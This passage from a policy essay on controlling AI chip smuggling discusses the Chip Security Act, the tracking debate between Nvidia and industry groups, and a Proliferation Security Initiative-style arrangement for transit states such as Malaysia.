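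Rehman (2026), a blogger who stresses that she has no legal background, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, and that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating objects first. This is a good point, because Super Micro's alleged partners had time to bring dummy servers out of storage before BIS arrived in December 2025.

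The chip industry's main objection is that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster acknowledged that they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Transformer also reports that Nvidia said its chips can already gather the necessary data. The claim that pings are infeasible therefore looks weak, though pings might still not catch a determined smuggler.

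Soon after the bill appeared, Hoefer (2025) objected more broadly, in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that location tracking was not yet a viable answer to diversion and risked doing more harm than good while Washington was negotiating AI deals with one country after another. A foreign buyer may well dislike a chip that reports its location to the American government, and could turn to a Chinese supplier instead. A cap that included China would weaken this objection, because Chinese chips would come under the same rules.

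### An arrangement like the PSI for chips

An arrangement for chips modelled on the Proliferation Security Initiative could define which chips it covers by processing score, as the American and Malaysian rules already do, so nobody would have to connect them to weapons of mass destruction. Participants would promise to outlaw moving such chips without approval, including through free trade zones, and to answer one another's questions about serial numbers within hours. Those promises would matter more than boarding rights at sea because most smuggled chips go by air. Participating flag states could still agree in advance to boardings, as Liberia and Panama have done for weapons.

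The regional units Harithas proposes could serve as a start. In them, BIS staff and officers on loan from local customs services would share intelligence and build risk profiles. Before the goods moved on, such a unit could compare the American export declaration with the one filed at the transit airport.

Transit states would want to know what they gained from this, since they would pay for the inspections, annoy their own shippers, and might be liable for delays to lawful goods. That liability would probably be modest. Holding ten H100 servers for a week deprives the owner of about $27,000 in use, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, so a common fund could compensate owners without much difficulty. Lost business is a bigger worry for a country like Malaysia, whose data-centre industry relies heavily on Chinese customers. Its government might accept checks on chips leaving the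 country but resist any that discouraged customers from coming.

Under the draft treaty, only members could buy AI chips freely, which would give transit countries a reason to join. For Malaysia, access to chips is worth far more than transit fees. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling the advanced chips, the factories and access to cloud computing could make a halt work even if some countries stayed outside. This is plausible for new chips, because a country that refused to join would have few places to buy them. It is less convincing for chips already in circulation, because a single airport outside the coalition could become the new smuggling route, much as traffic may have moved away from Kuala Lumpur after July 2025.

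China's participation would matter most. Without China, an arrangement for chips would look like American export policy, and China's neighbours would have to risk offending either China or the United States. If both countries wanted a cap on computing power, they could ask the Security Council to require every UN member to control the transit of AI chips, as Resolution 1540 did for weapons-related goods. Russia, Britain or France could still veto the resolution.
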